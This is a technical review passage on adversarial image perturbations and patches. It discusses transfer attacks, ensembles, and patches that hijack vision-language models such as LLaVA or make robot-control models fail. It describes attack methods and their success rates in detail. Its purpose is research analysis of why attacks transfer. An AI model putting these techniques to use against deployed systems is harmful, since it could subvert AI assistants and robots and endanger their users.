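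Targeted attacks, again from a ResNet-50 at 16/255, differ more in how well they transfer. SU, which optimises the perturbation on both the whole image and a random crop, produces the chosen label for every image on the surrogate, but for an average of only 5.4% of images on the seven other models. L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, also reaches 100% on the surrogate and averages 77.6% on the other seven. On the adversarially trained model, L2T succeeds on only 0.2% of images, and almost every other targeted attack does as badly. The exception is OPS, which reaches 45.2% on that model but averages only 23.7% on the seven ordinary ones. The benchmark does not explain this reversal.

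### Gradients from the neighbourhood

An attacker can also leave the image as it is and compute gradients at several points around the current x + δ to find a broad region of high loss instead of a narrow peak. The target's loss surface will not match the surrogate's exactly, and a small mismatch is enough to miss a narrow peak.

A short calculation shows why averaging has this effect. Add random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every pixel value. To second order, the average loss is

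ℓ(δ) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²ℓ/∂δᵢ².

At a peak in the loss, the second derivatives are negative, and they are more negative the sharper the peak. An attack that maximises the average loss around a point will therefore end at a slightly lower peak if the surface around it is flatter. VMI-FGSM uses nearby gradients to steady each step. MEF searches for points where even the lowest loss nearby is high, and its perturbations transfer far better.

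*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (Mi, Zhong and Li, 2026) introduces LPAA, an attack that builds the neighbours from the current perturbation instead of from random noise, so they reflect what the search has found so far. To make each neighbour, LPAA sets a random 95% of the perturbation's values to zero, multiplies the remaining 5% by 35 and adds the result to the image. At each step, it averages the gradients computed at 20 such neighbours, each made with a different random mask.

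LPAA can change all 150,528 pixel values at each step, although Mi and colleagues say that each mask defines a subspace. The mask only determines the point at which the attack computes the gradient. The gradient still has an entry for every pixel value, and the finished perturbation contains no mask. The sampled points lie far outside the budget. Keeping 5% of the values and multiplying them by 35 gives an L2 norm about 7.8 times that of the current perturbation. A value already at the limit of 16/255 would grow to more than twice the whole brightness range.

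With a ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, LPAA fools ten other models on an average of 78.5% of images. PGN, an attack that samples random neighbours, reaches 75.0%, and SIA, which transforms the image block by block, reaches 69.7%. On the surrogate itself, LPAA does slightly worse than PGN (94.9% against 96.9%). Mi and colleagues did not compare LPAA with MEF or OPS. Both attacks score higher in Wang and colleagues' benchmark than LPAA does in Mi and colleagues' study on the same four families of transformer, but the two studies used different images.

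Much of LPAA's success comes from its starting perturbation, which Mi and colleagues find with a preliminary search before the first round of masking. Without this search, average success on the other convolutional networks falls from 87.2% to 64.6%, well below PGN. In their cleanest test of the masks, they use them in place of random neighbours in four existing attacks, with the improved start in both versions. The masks raise success by 2.0 to 4.3 percentage points.

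The study also varied the share of values kept and the multiplier together. As the multiplier rose from 10 to 50, the best share fell from 15% to 5%, but the best success rate on convolutional networks stayed between 85% and 89%. At these best settings, the product of share and multiplier was always between 1.5 and 2.5. So the sampled perturbation needed roughly the right total strength, but between shares of 5% and 15%, the number of dimensions supplying it mattered little. Outside that range, masking could hurt the attack. With only 1% of the values kept, success never exceeded 66%, perhaps because too little of the perturbation was left to guide the search.

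### Random changes to the surrogate's weights

Attacks may also overfit to particular weights inside the surrogate. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on finished targeted perturbations. For each perturbation, they scored every weight wᵢ of a ResNet-50 by wᵢ² ∂²ℓ/∂wᵢ², which approximates how much the loss would change without that weight. They then deleted the 0.5% of weights with the highest scores and retested the perturbation on the resulting network.

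Before the deletion, all the attacks compared produced the chosen label on about 98% of images. Afterwards, an attack using random resizing and padding succeeded on 16.0%, and the best existing method on 51.3%. Deleting the 0.5% of weights with the lowest values made almost no difference. A perturbation that stops working when 0.5% of the surrogate's weights are deleted is unlikely to work on a network with entirely different weights.

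RaPA, their own attack, deletes a fresh random set of weights each time it computes a gradient. For a ResNet-50 it removes 5% of them, and only in the normalisation layers and the final linear layer, because applying the same treatment to the convolutional layers worked less well. If the attack deletes each weight with a small probability p, the average loss is approximately

ℓ + (p(1 − p)/2) Σᵢ wᵢ² ∂²ℓ/∂wᵢ².

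The added term is the sum of the importance scores from the deletion test. A targeted attack minimises its loss, so this term penalises perturbations that depend heavily on a few weights. The formula has the same form as the formula for noisy neighbours, but with the noise in the network instead of the image. It is only a rough approximation because it omits the first-order effect of removing weights, but the deletion test supports it. RaPA's perturbations still succeeded on 64.5% of images after the test removed the network's most important weights.

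Su and colleagues tested targeted attacks at 16/255, using a ResNet-50 as surrogate and six targets: five models built wholly or partly from transformers, and CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs. They gave every attack the same number of gradients per step, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Random resizing and padding had an average success rate of 2.3%, compared with 33.3% for FTM, the best earlier method, and 45.0% for RaPA. RaPA's rate ranged from 15.6% on CLIP to 75.4% on LeViT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. With a DenseNet-121 as surrogate, FTM averaged 22.8% and RaPA 40.3%.

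RaPA's lead depends on enough computation. With 300 steps and one gradient per step, it averaged 54.5% over a wider set of 16 models, while CFM, a rival that mixes features of other images into the surrogate's internal layers, averaged 59.2%. With 500 steps and five gradients per step, RaPA reached 70.4% and CFM 65.1%. Longer searches made the plain attacks in earlier comparisons worse on other models, but they helped here, presumably because the surrogate kept changing before the perturbation could fit its details.

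### Ensembles of surrogates

Deleting weights at random produces many variants of one network, but they all come from the same training run. An attacker with several separately trained models can average their losses, so that each step has to work against all of them. In the linear example, averaging the gradients of nine surrogates would cut the noise from nine parts to one part and raise the gain on the target from 0.32 to 0.71, with every pixel still a free parameter.

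In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the momentum attack using only a ResNet-50 fooled the four transformer-type models on 22.8% of images on average. The earlier four-surrogate attack, which adds three more convolutional networks, averaged 54.4% at the same budget. BSR reached 77.1% on the same four models with only the ResNet-50, so using varied views of the image can improve transfer more than adding a few networks. Averaging over the four surrogates does not remove what they share with one another but not with transformers.

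Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates to 64. They drew them from public collections covering many architectures, including transformers, and ran a targeted attack with 40 steps at a budget of 8/255, half the usual one. They tested it on 100 images, five chosen classes and seven models outside the ensemble. With M surrogates, the success rate followed

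success rate ≈ a log M + C,

where a depends on the target model's architecture, and C also on the chosen class and the attack's settings. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The trend has to end before 100%, and for small ensembles the results depend strongly on which models happen to be in them. To see a similar trend for untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255, because at larger budgets success soon reached 100%.

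The larger ensembles also worked better against defences, even though all the surrogates were trained normally. Liu and colleagues report gains, apparently in percentage points, of more than 20 against adversarially trained models, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 70 against the denoiser.

With simple averaging, the average gradient became steadily shorter as the ensemble grew to 30 models, because the gradients of ordinary networks point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel out. A sign-based attack takes steps of the same size however short the gradient is, but many of the signs will be wrong once the part the gradients share is small compared with the remaining noise. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with an optimiser that favours directions common to the surrogates' gradients. They also changed the image's frequencies at random before computing each gradient.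 With cars as the chosen class, the frequency changes raised success on one transformer from 44% to 65%, so input transformations and ensembles can complement each other.

Their theory has a direct bearing on the parameter count. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population of possible targets, the finished perturbation's average loss on that population exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

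d/(2M),

where d is the number of pixel values. This is the common claim in mathematical form: more parameters widen the gap and more models narrow it. But with d = 150,528 and M = 64, the formula gives 1,176, while the measured losses lie between 0 and about 10. Bringing the gap down to 1 would take some 75,000 surrogates. The formula is meant for very large ensembles and says nothing useful about 64 models, let alone the 12 that proved enough for strong transfer in another of their experiments. Liu and colleagues themselves treat it as motivation, since their surrogates are not independent draws. Real models share far more than such a worst-case count of parameters allows for.

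### More parameters than pixels

The attacks above keep the parameter count fixed. A multi-resolution parametrisation raises it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, write a perturbation as a sum of small images at several resolutions, each enlarged to full size:

δ = Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ),

where Pᵣ has r by r pixels and three colours. They report that perturbations built this way look like recognisable objects by default, whereas ordinary ones look like noise. They call the method a strong "transfer prior", meaning that it steers the search towards perturbations that also work on other models, and they used it to attack large vision-language models.

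Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, apply the same idea to making whole pictures. They optimise an image until CLIP judges that it matches a caption. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the image and the text belong together. The picture is

½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)),

with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. The tanh keeps every value between 0 and 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's parametrisation.

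The largest component alone has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, as many as the image, so any smaller component takes the total above the number of pixel values. Fort and Whitaker number the components P₁ to P₂₂₄. If that includes every whole-number size, the total is

3 × (1² + 2² + … + 224²) = 11,314,800,

about 75 times the number of pixel values. If the sizes instead doubled from 1 to 128 and ended with 224, the total would be 216,063, or 44% more than the image has. Either way, the extra parameters add no new images, because the largest component can already produce every one. By the strict definition of the search dimension, which counts only independent parameters, k is still 150,528.

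The extra parameters change the path of the search. For example, a perturbation of a four-pixel strip can be the sum of components with one, two and four values, seven parameters in all, with the smaller components enlarged by repeating their values. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the single value of the coarsest component has a gradient of 4 because it affects all four pixels. Each value of the middle component has a gradient of 2, and each value of the finest has a gradient of 1. A gradient step of size α therefore changes every pixel by α(4 + 2 + 1) = 7α. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1, −1, −1), the coarsest component has a gradient of zero and each pixel changes by 3α in magnitude. If it is (1, −1, 1, −1), only the finest component has a nonzero gradient, and each pixel changes by α in magnitude.

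The same strength of gradient thus moves a uniform pattern seven times as far as the finest one. The effect resembles giving more weight to the gradient's low frequencies. The search can still produce any pattern, but fine detail takes longer to build up than coarse patterns do, which matters when the search is limited, as it is in Fort and Whitaker's 100 steps of gradient descent. Fort and Whitaker's finished pictures have a frequency spectrum close to that of natural photographs, in which strength falls steeply as the patterns get finer.

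Fort and Whitaker make a controlled comparison with plain pixels. Optimising the pixels directly gives a picture that looks like noise. Adding random shifts, pixel noise and a group of CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent content. When the only further change is to use the sum of resolutions, the result is a recognisable scene. The comparison isolates the effect of the parametrisation well, but it only covers how the pictures look, with no perturbation budget and no success rate on other models. It shows that many more parameters can lead to smoother and more natural patterns. Testing whether they also improve transfer would require the same comparison on unseen models at a fixed ε. Without that test, if a successful attack also uses random shifts and several surrogates, its transfer could be due to those.

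Fort and Lakshminarayanan also use several resolutions as a defence, with the opposite effect on the attacker. Their classifier for 32 by 32 images receives copies reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, then enlarged back to 32 by 32. This turns the image's 3,072 values into 12,288 inputs. The attacker still controls only the original image, so a single change has to work on all the copies at once. The researchers describe this as effectively reducing the attacker's dimension, even though the model has more inputs.

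### Transfer between vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models often optimise the perturbation until a surrogate model gives the altered picture nearly the same embedding (internal representation) as a target image, say of a cat. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues did this with 12 CLIP models as surrogates and every pixel value free to change. They then asked nine other models, six of them commercial and all from 2024 or earlier, to describe the altered pictures. They counted an attack as a success if the description mentioned the target object.

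The attack's success rate, averaged over five target objects, was between 32% and 58% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and between 73% and 86% at 16/255, depending on the model. It varied more with the target object than with the model. On GPT-4o at 16/255, the attack succeeded for 99% of images with a cat as the target but only 52% with a car.

The higher figures are hard to interpret because a model that mentions a cat may be describing one that is faintly visible in the image. Liu and colleagues observe that perturbations from large ensembles begin to look like the target object, and that at 16/255 or more the task approaches generating a new image. Under a stricter measure, which rejects visibly damaged pictures, success rates were over 30% for most target objects at 8/255. This is still substantial transfer for perturbations with 150,528 free values.

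Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse. They optimised universal images, each meant to steer a model's answers to many prompts, and tested them on more than 40 vision-language models. The images worked on the models used to optimise them but transferred little or not at all to others, even when optimised on several models together. Transfer was partially successful only between nearly identical models, such as different training stages of the same model.

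The two studies had different goals. Liu and colleagues fitted each perturbation to a single picture and needed only to change what the model appears to see. If the part of the model that processes images represents the picture as a cat, the language part will mention a cat. CLIP surrogates suit this aim because many vision-language models process images in a similar way, and Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such models to the shared embedding space that CLIP-style training produces. A universal image has to control the text itself across many prompts. That depends on how each model connects its image features to its language part, which can differ even between models that represent a picture's content very similarly.

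The surrogates, the measures of success and the number of conditions on each image also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference made transfer fail. It does not support the parameter count as the explanation, because both groups could change every pixel. A closer test would use the same surrogates and target models for both aims, first changing the description of one picture and then influencing many answers in a fixed way.

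## Patches: fewer pixels, larger changes and varying positions

Patches often work on pictures the attacker never used in training, and sometimes on other models too. This doesn't by itself show that fewer parameters make an attack more general, because patches also make larger changes to the pixels they cover, and the attacker usually varies their position during training. Either difference could explain the result.

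### Training a patch

A printed sticker has to work from whatever angle and distance the camera sees it, but ordinary perturbations tend to fail when the view changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) addressed this by introducing Expectation over Transformation, which averages over random views much as the random-resizing attacks do. Brown and colleagues adapted this method to patches.

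1. Draw some training images at random and, for each, a random position, size and rotation for the patch.
2. Transform the patch accordingly and paste it into the image.
3. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen class, and average it over the images.
4. Use the gradient of this average to update the contents of the patch. The model and the images stay as they are.

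With θ for the contents of the patch, the attacker looks for the θ that maximises

E[log Pr(c | A(θ, x, l, t))].

Here c is the chosen class, x a random image, l a random position and t a random rescaling and rotation. A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, and E is the average over x, l and t.

If the patch only shifts, without rotation or scaling, then by the chain rule the gradient for each patch value equals the gradient for the image value it covers. The attacker therefore cuts the window under the patch out of each image's gradient and averages these windows. The 7,500 values of a 50 by 50 RGB patch have to work at 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions in every 224 by 224 training image.

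Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the same five, trained others on a single model each, and trained a third kind on four models and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 images. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a toaster, the target class, which fooled the models far less often than the trained patches did. They also printed a patch and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence without the patch, and as a toaster with 99% confidence with it.

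"Adversarial Patch" argues that an ImageNet classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous object in a picture, because it has to give one label even when there are several objects. On this account, the patch works because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If this is right, a patch with any number of parameters could transfer between models because they all learned the same task.

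### Equal budgets by which measure?

Suppose a full-resolution perturbation changes every value by the full amount of a common budget, ε = 8/255, and a 50 by 50 patch changes each of its values by 0.5, the most a mid-grey pixel can change.

| | Full resolution | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 150,528 | 7,500 |
| Largest change to a value (L∞) | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| L2 norm | 12.2 | 43.3 |
| Sum of all changes | 4,722 | 3,750 |

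The patch has 5% as many parameters as the full-resolution perturbation and makes 79% as much total change, but its L2 norm is 3.6 times as large and its L∞ norm 16 times as large. Comparing the two attacks on equal terms requires choosing which measure to match, and the patch's strength depends on that choice. With equal L∞ norms, the patch could change each value by only 8/255, and its L2 norm would fall to 2.7. With equal L2 norms, it could change each value by 0.14, or about 36/255. Matching the total change would require changing each value by 0.63, which is more than is possible for a mid-grey pixel.

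For a linear classifier, the sum is the most informative of these measures. If the weights under the patch are of average size, the patch in the table has about 79% of the effect of the full-resolution perturbation. This agrees with the earlier formula, by which a patch covering 5% of the values needs 20 times the L∞ budget, or 20 × 8/255 ≈ 0.63. So the patch may be nearly as strong as a typical full-resolution attack, even though it has few parameters and its changes are concentrated in a small area.

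A patch may work better on another model than a full-resolution perturbation because its changes are larger. Brown and colleagues point out that defences against small perturbations may not stop large local ones. An attacker can also restrict what a patch looks like without reducing its number of parameters. When Brown and colleagues trained patches to stay close to a tie-dye pattern, the patches remained largely effective. But they still replaced whatever was behind them, so the change to the image remained large.

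### Fixed and moving patches

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence on the effect of patch position in *Image Hijacks*. They attacked LLaVA, a vision-language model that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each attack image had to make the model behave in a chosen way, whatever the user typed. They compared whole-image perturbations, patches in a fixed position, and patches placed at random positions during both training and testing.

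The table gives success rates for a simpler and a harder behaviour on user inputs that were not in the training data. The parameter counts follow from the patch sizes in a 224 by 224 image.

| Restriction | Free parameters | Simpler behaviour | Harder behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no limit | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole image, ε = 8/255 | 150,528 | 99% | 73% |
| Whole image, ε = 4/255 | 150,528 | 94% | 80% |
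| Whole image, ε = 2/255 | 150,528 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 by 100 | 30,000 | 100% | 92% |
| Fixed patch, 80 by 80 | 19,200 | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 60 by 60 | 10,800 | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 40 by 40 | 4,800 | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 by 200 | 120,000 | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 by 160 | 76,800 | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 120 by 120 | 43,200 | 0% | 0% |

Moving the patch makes the task much harder. A moving patch of 120 by 120 pixels never succeeded, even though it has four times as many free values as a fixed patch of 60 by 60, which almost always produced the simpler behaviour.

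Bailey and colleagues could make out words from the intended output in many of the moving patches, along with a few objects and a creature's face. They found no such features in the fixed patches or the unrestricted images. They hypothesize that a moving patch cannot overfit to specific circuits (groups of connected units inside the network), so it has to use features that the model interprets the same way wherever they appear.

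Varied position explains the recognisable features better than a small number of parameters does. The fixed patches were the smallest but had no recognisable features, while the moving patches that worked had them and were between 2.5 and 11 times as large as the fixed ones that worked. Having more space for words and objects doesn't explain the difference either, because the unrestricted images had even more space and also lacked these features.

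The evidence is limited because Bailey and colleagues judged the features by eye, on one model, and their published examples do not include a fixed and a moving patch of the same size. They also did not look inside the network for the circuits they hypothesized. Still, LLaVA's image encoder offers a plausible mechanism, because it cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels before processing it. A fixed patch always lines up with this grid in the same way, so its fine detail can be tuned to the exact contents of each square. A moving patch can line up with the grid in 14 × 14 = 196 ways. Most fine detail tuned to one alignment would be cut up differently in the others, but a word or an object would still be recognizable.

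The linear example of transfer also applies to positions if we treat each position as a model. A patch fitted to one position gains 3.16 there but only 0.32 anywhere else. If the attacker averages the gradients of 100 positions, the noise shrinks from nine parts to 0.09, and the patch gains about 0.96 at a new position. That is three times what the fixed patch gains at a new position, but less than a third of what it gains at its own. This suggests why a patch has to be larger if it must work at varying positions.

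As with other input transformations, averaging over positions does not stop a patch from exploiting features peculiar to the network it was trained on, so a patch that works everywhere in the picture may still fail on another model. Bailey and colleagues found that their attacks failed on vision-language models they had not used in training, but they do not give separate transfer results for moving patches.

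Moving patches survived random noise and JPEG compression well. Bailey and colleagues think this suggests that the patches' recognisable features drive the model's behaviour, because people can also recognise such features through noise. The size of the changes may also partly explain why the patches survived. In the same test, whole-image perturbations survived noise better when they had a larger ε, and successful moving patches replaced at least half of the image.

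### Transfer between robot models

Researchers have studied patch transfer especially in vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's next movement. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained patches of 50 by 50 pixels on versions of OpenVLA, a public model of this kind. They tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of robot tasks, using 100 attempts per group. They placed the patches where they would not cover the objects the robot needed.

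The table compares UPA-RFAS with an earlier attack, UADA, in the version that was strongest on the surrogate. It shows how often the robot completed its task, averaged over the four groups, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The surrogate was trained on either simulated or real footage. OpenVLA-oft-w is a version of OpenVLA retrained on all four groups together, while OpenVLA-oft refers to four versions, each retrained on one group. The last model, π0, has a different architecture and training data.

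| Surrogate's footage | Patch | White-box | OpenVLA-oft-w | OpenVLA-oft | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | none | 76.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Simulated | UADA | 0.0% | 41.3% | 61.3% | 91.5% |
| Simulated | UPA-RFAS | 0.5% | 5.8% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| Real | UADA | 0.0% | 65.0% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Real | UPA-RFAS | 2.8% | 40.3% | 61.5% | 83.5% |

Both attacks have 7,500 free values. UADA stopped the robot completely in the white-box test, but OpenVLA-oft still succeeded on 84.5% of tasks when the surrogate had been trained on real footage. UPA-RFAS was slightly weaker in the white-box test and much stronger on the retrained models. Lu and colleagues say that most existing patches overfit to a single model. Having few parameters evidently does not prevent this overfitting, and neither does random placement, which both attacks use in training.

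The attacks differ mainly in what they maximise. UADA maximises the error in the robot's predicted movement. UPA-RFAS pushes the surrogate's internal image features away from their usual values. Further terms in its objective draw the model's attention to the patch and disturb the match between image and instruction. During training, it also adds a faint perturbation that counteracts the patch, to imitate an adversarially trained surrogate.

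Lu and colleagues removed these components one at a time, keeping the patch size fixed. Without the feature objective, task success on OpenVLA-oft rose from 61.5% to 85.8%, so most of the attack's effect disappeared. Removing the attention term, the instruction term or the faint perturbation raised task success by only 0.8 to 2 points. With 400 attempts, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

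They chose the feature objective because the surrogate's and the target's features turned out to be closely related. A linear map from the surrogate's features accounted for about 65% of the variance in the target's. Suppose the target's features equal the surrogate's features multiplied by a matrix M, plus a remainder that the patch changes by at most r. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by a distance D, it moves the target's by at least

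σD − r,

where σ is the smallest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The number of free parameters does not appear in this bound. The guarantee is weak in practice, however, because σ may be close to zero when there are many features, and a linear map that misses 35% of the variance can leave a large r.

The results also depend on how closely the models are related. The OpenVLA-oft models descend from the surrogate, and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) treats this situation as the main threat, with an attacker training a patch on a public model and using it against versions that others have fine-tuned for new tasks. On π0, which does not descend from OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS reduced task success by only 6 to 8.5 points, and UADA by 0.5 to 3. Lu and colleagues also tried their patch on a physical robot with three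 tasks, and every attempt failed, but they ran only a few trials.

UADA's patches looked much like the robot's gripper, in both simulated and real footage. Lu and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign of overfitting to one robot's appearance, whereas Bailey and colleagues, in *Image Hijacks*, took recognisable features as a sign that a patch had avoided overfitting. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise finds that a patch creates strong robot-like features at its location in the model's image encoder and changes the features across the rest of the image.

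Both readings may be correct. A gripper affects a model in the same way wherever it appears in the image, so it suits a patch that has to move. Whether the patch also works on a second model depends on how that model's output responds to the gripper. Recognisable content may therefore be a sign that a patch works at many positions, but not that it works on many models.

### The effect of patch size

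Three of these studies vary only the size of the patch. In *Image Hijacks*, success on the simpler behaviour rose from 0% to 95% as the fixed patch grew from 40 to 60 pixels on a side. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the robot's view, again in LIBERO, and found that all the models failed more often as the patch grew.

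Lu and colleagues measured the effect on transfer, from the surrogate trained on real footage to OpenVLA-oft:

| Share of the image | Free parameters (approximate) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,500 | 79.8% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 61.5% |
| 7% | 10,500 | 39.0% |
| 10% | 15,100 | 20.8% |

Transfer improved with each increase in the number of parameters, by far more than chance would explain, contrary to the common claim that more parameters make transfer worse. The trend was less regular within single groups of tasks. In one group, for instance, the robot completed more tasks with the 10% patch (41%) than with the 7% patch (28%).

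A larger patch has more parameters, but it also covers more of the image and makes a larger total change, so these experiments do not show that the additional parameters help. Enlarging the patch from 3% to 10% of the image multiplies both the area and the number of parameters by 3.3, and the largest possible L2 norm by 1.8. Lu and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to the area, suggesting that a larger patch is more likely to reach the parts of the image that determine the robot's movements. Hiding part of the view seems to matter less, since a patch of random noise reduced task success only from 76.5% to 71.7% in their white-box test.

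To isolate the effect of the number of parameters, an experimenter could make the pattern coarser while keeping the patch's area the same. A pattern of 25 by 25 pixels, enlarged to 50 by 50, has 1,875 parameters instead of 7,500 but covers the same pixels and can change them just as much. Building the patch from a few learned patterns would also reduce the number of parameters without reducing the area. None of the three studies makes such a comparison.

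The fixed patches in *Image Hijacks* also allow a rough check of the linear formula. At full resolution, the attack failed with ε = 2/255 and usually succeeded with 4/255. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has about one value for every 31 in the image, so by the formula for random pixel values it would need changes of between 63/255 and 125/255. A mid-grey pixel has just enough room to change by that much in either direction, yet the patch never succeeded. In this case, the patch was weaker than its number of parameters would suggest. Several things could explain the shortfall, since the formula is only a rough baseline for patches, and Bailey and colleagues trained them with a different step size from the one they used for whole images.

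### Patches against noise over the whole image

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares patches with full-resolution perturbations. Both attacks query the model and use only its answers, so the comparison does not measure transfer. The paper's patch method, HardPatch, divides the image into 49 squares and blacks out each in turn to measure how much the answer changes. It then replaces the most sensitive squares, up to four, with noise and adjusts the noise using further queries.

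With a stated budget of 16/255 for both, HardPatch succeeded 81% of the time with 150 queries, while noise over the whole image succeeded 69% of the time with 300. The noise needed ε = 64/255 to do about as well as the patches, and at that level it was plainly visible. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the search space, applying the common claim about the number of parameters to the number of queries. In a 224 by 224 image, four square patches contain 12,288 values, about a twelfth of the total.

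But the attacks differ in more than the number of values, because HardPatch first finds where the model is most sensitive. Ai and colleagues measured how much this helps by scoring each attack on the similarity between the model's answer and the answer the attacker wanted. Averaged over four models and three tasks, the similarity was 0.45 for unaltered images, 0.70 for four squares in random order and 0.85 for the four most sensitive squares. The last two attacks have the same number of parameters, so more than a third of the total gain came from choosing the right places.

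The area covered made surprisingly little difference. When Ai and colleagues divided the image into 25, 49 or 81 squares and replaced at most four, the share of the image they could replace fell from 16% to 5%, but the average similarity fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. With 49 squares in the image, reducing the number replaced from four to one lowered the average similarity to 0.66. The method spends a fixed number of search steps on each square, so this second test reduced both the area and the amount of searching.

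The budgets may not be equal either. Replacing a square with random noise will normally change its pixels by much more than 16/255, and the paper does not explain how the limit applies to a replacement. The method also tries 200 random variations at every step, so a single step would take more than the 150 queries reported for a whole attack, unless the researchers count queries differently. The comparison shows that a well-placed local attack can be efficient, but not that the number of parameters is the reason.

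An attack can also have few parameters and still alter every pixel. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, start from a texture of 64 by 64 pixels and tile it across the image. The texture has 12,288 values, as many as four of HardPatch's squares combined, but it changes each pixel only slightly. They report that images made for one vision-language model work almost as well on three others, and succeed on 38% to 50% of attempts against three commercial models.

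Their attack also changes the text of the prompt. In one test, removing the text change lowered the similarity to the desired answer from 0.87 to 0.69, so the transfer results cannot be attributed to the texture alone. The scores may also be unreliable. For several models, the new attack scores exactly 0.050 higher than a rival on every task, and many of the transfer scores differ from the original ones by a similar constant. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce such regular differences, so this study adds little to the evidence on tiled patterns.

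## Patches drawn from learned low-dimensional spaces

An attacker can use very few free parameters without reducing the patch's area. To do this, the attacker collects examples, either finished adversarial patches or ordinary photographs, and learns from them a rule that turns a short list of numbers into a patch, then searches over those numbers. Unlike shrinking the patch, this method also adds information from the examples.

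### Eigenpatches

In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the smallest version of YOLOv7 from finding people. YOLOv7 is an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds. The researchers trained 375 patches in much the same way as Brown and colleagues. They pasted each patch onto the people in a set of photographs, varied its position, angle and colours at random, and adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's confidence that it had found anything. All the patches started from random noise, but they were trained with five combinations of settings.

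Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of examples varies most, in descending order. It is closely related to the method by which Dohmatob and colleagues picked the leading eigenvectors of gradients. Here the examples are finished patches, so each direction is a patch-sized pattern, or eigenpatch. If P̄ is the average patch, E₁ to Eₖ are the first k eigenpatches and λ₁ to λₖ are their weights, a new patch is

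P̂ = P̄ + λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λₖEₖ.

(The published formula omits P̄, which PCA normally subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.)

A colour patch of H by W pixels has 3HW free values, which the formula replaces with k. With 20 eigenpatches, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 20 free values instead of 7,500 but still covers all 2,500 pixels.

Bayer and colleagues recreated each of the 375 patches from the first k eigenpatches, using the weights that best matched the original pixels, and measured how well each recreation worked. This is simpler than searching for the best weights with PGD, which an attacker could do here as with any mix of fixed patterns.

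Their measure is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The table uses the stricter of their two versions, which averages the score over ten thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The last column, calculated from their results, is the fall in the score divided by the fall that the original patches caused.

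| Patch | Free parameters | Detection score | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | |
| Plain grey | 1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Recreated | 2 | 0.58 | 36% |
| Recreated | 8 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Recreated | 32 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Recreated | 64 | 0.49 | 61% |
| Recreated | 128 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Recreated | 256 | 0.41 | 83% |
| Original | every pixel value | 0.35 | 100% |

The grey patches did not impair detection, so the others must do more than hide part of a person. Eight weights recover more than half of the original effect, but going from eight to 32 adds nothing, and the rest returns slowly as more are added. Once the average is subtracted, 375 patches can differ in at most 374 independent directions, so 374 eigenpatches would recreate every patch exactly. The last 118, which describe the smallest differences between the patches, therefore account for about a sixth of the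 effect. PCA ranks directions by how much the pixels vary, but the detector may react strongly to a pattern that varies little.

These figures probably understate how strong patches from this space can be, because the weights are chosen to minimise pixel error without taking the detector into account. A gradient search over the same eight weights might find a stronger patch. Bayer and colleagues suggest using the recreated patches as starting points for training new ones, with every pixel optimised.

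They also varied the number of patches from which they learned the eigenpatches, using up to 64 components each time. The results hardly changed beyond about eight patches. Recreations based on only two patches were surprisingly strong, lowering the detector's average on the more lenient version of the score from 0.73 to 0.52. Two eigenpatches learned from all 375 patches lowered it only to 0.63, and it took 256 of them to reach 0.51.

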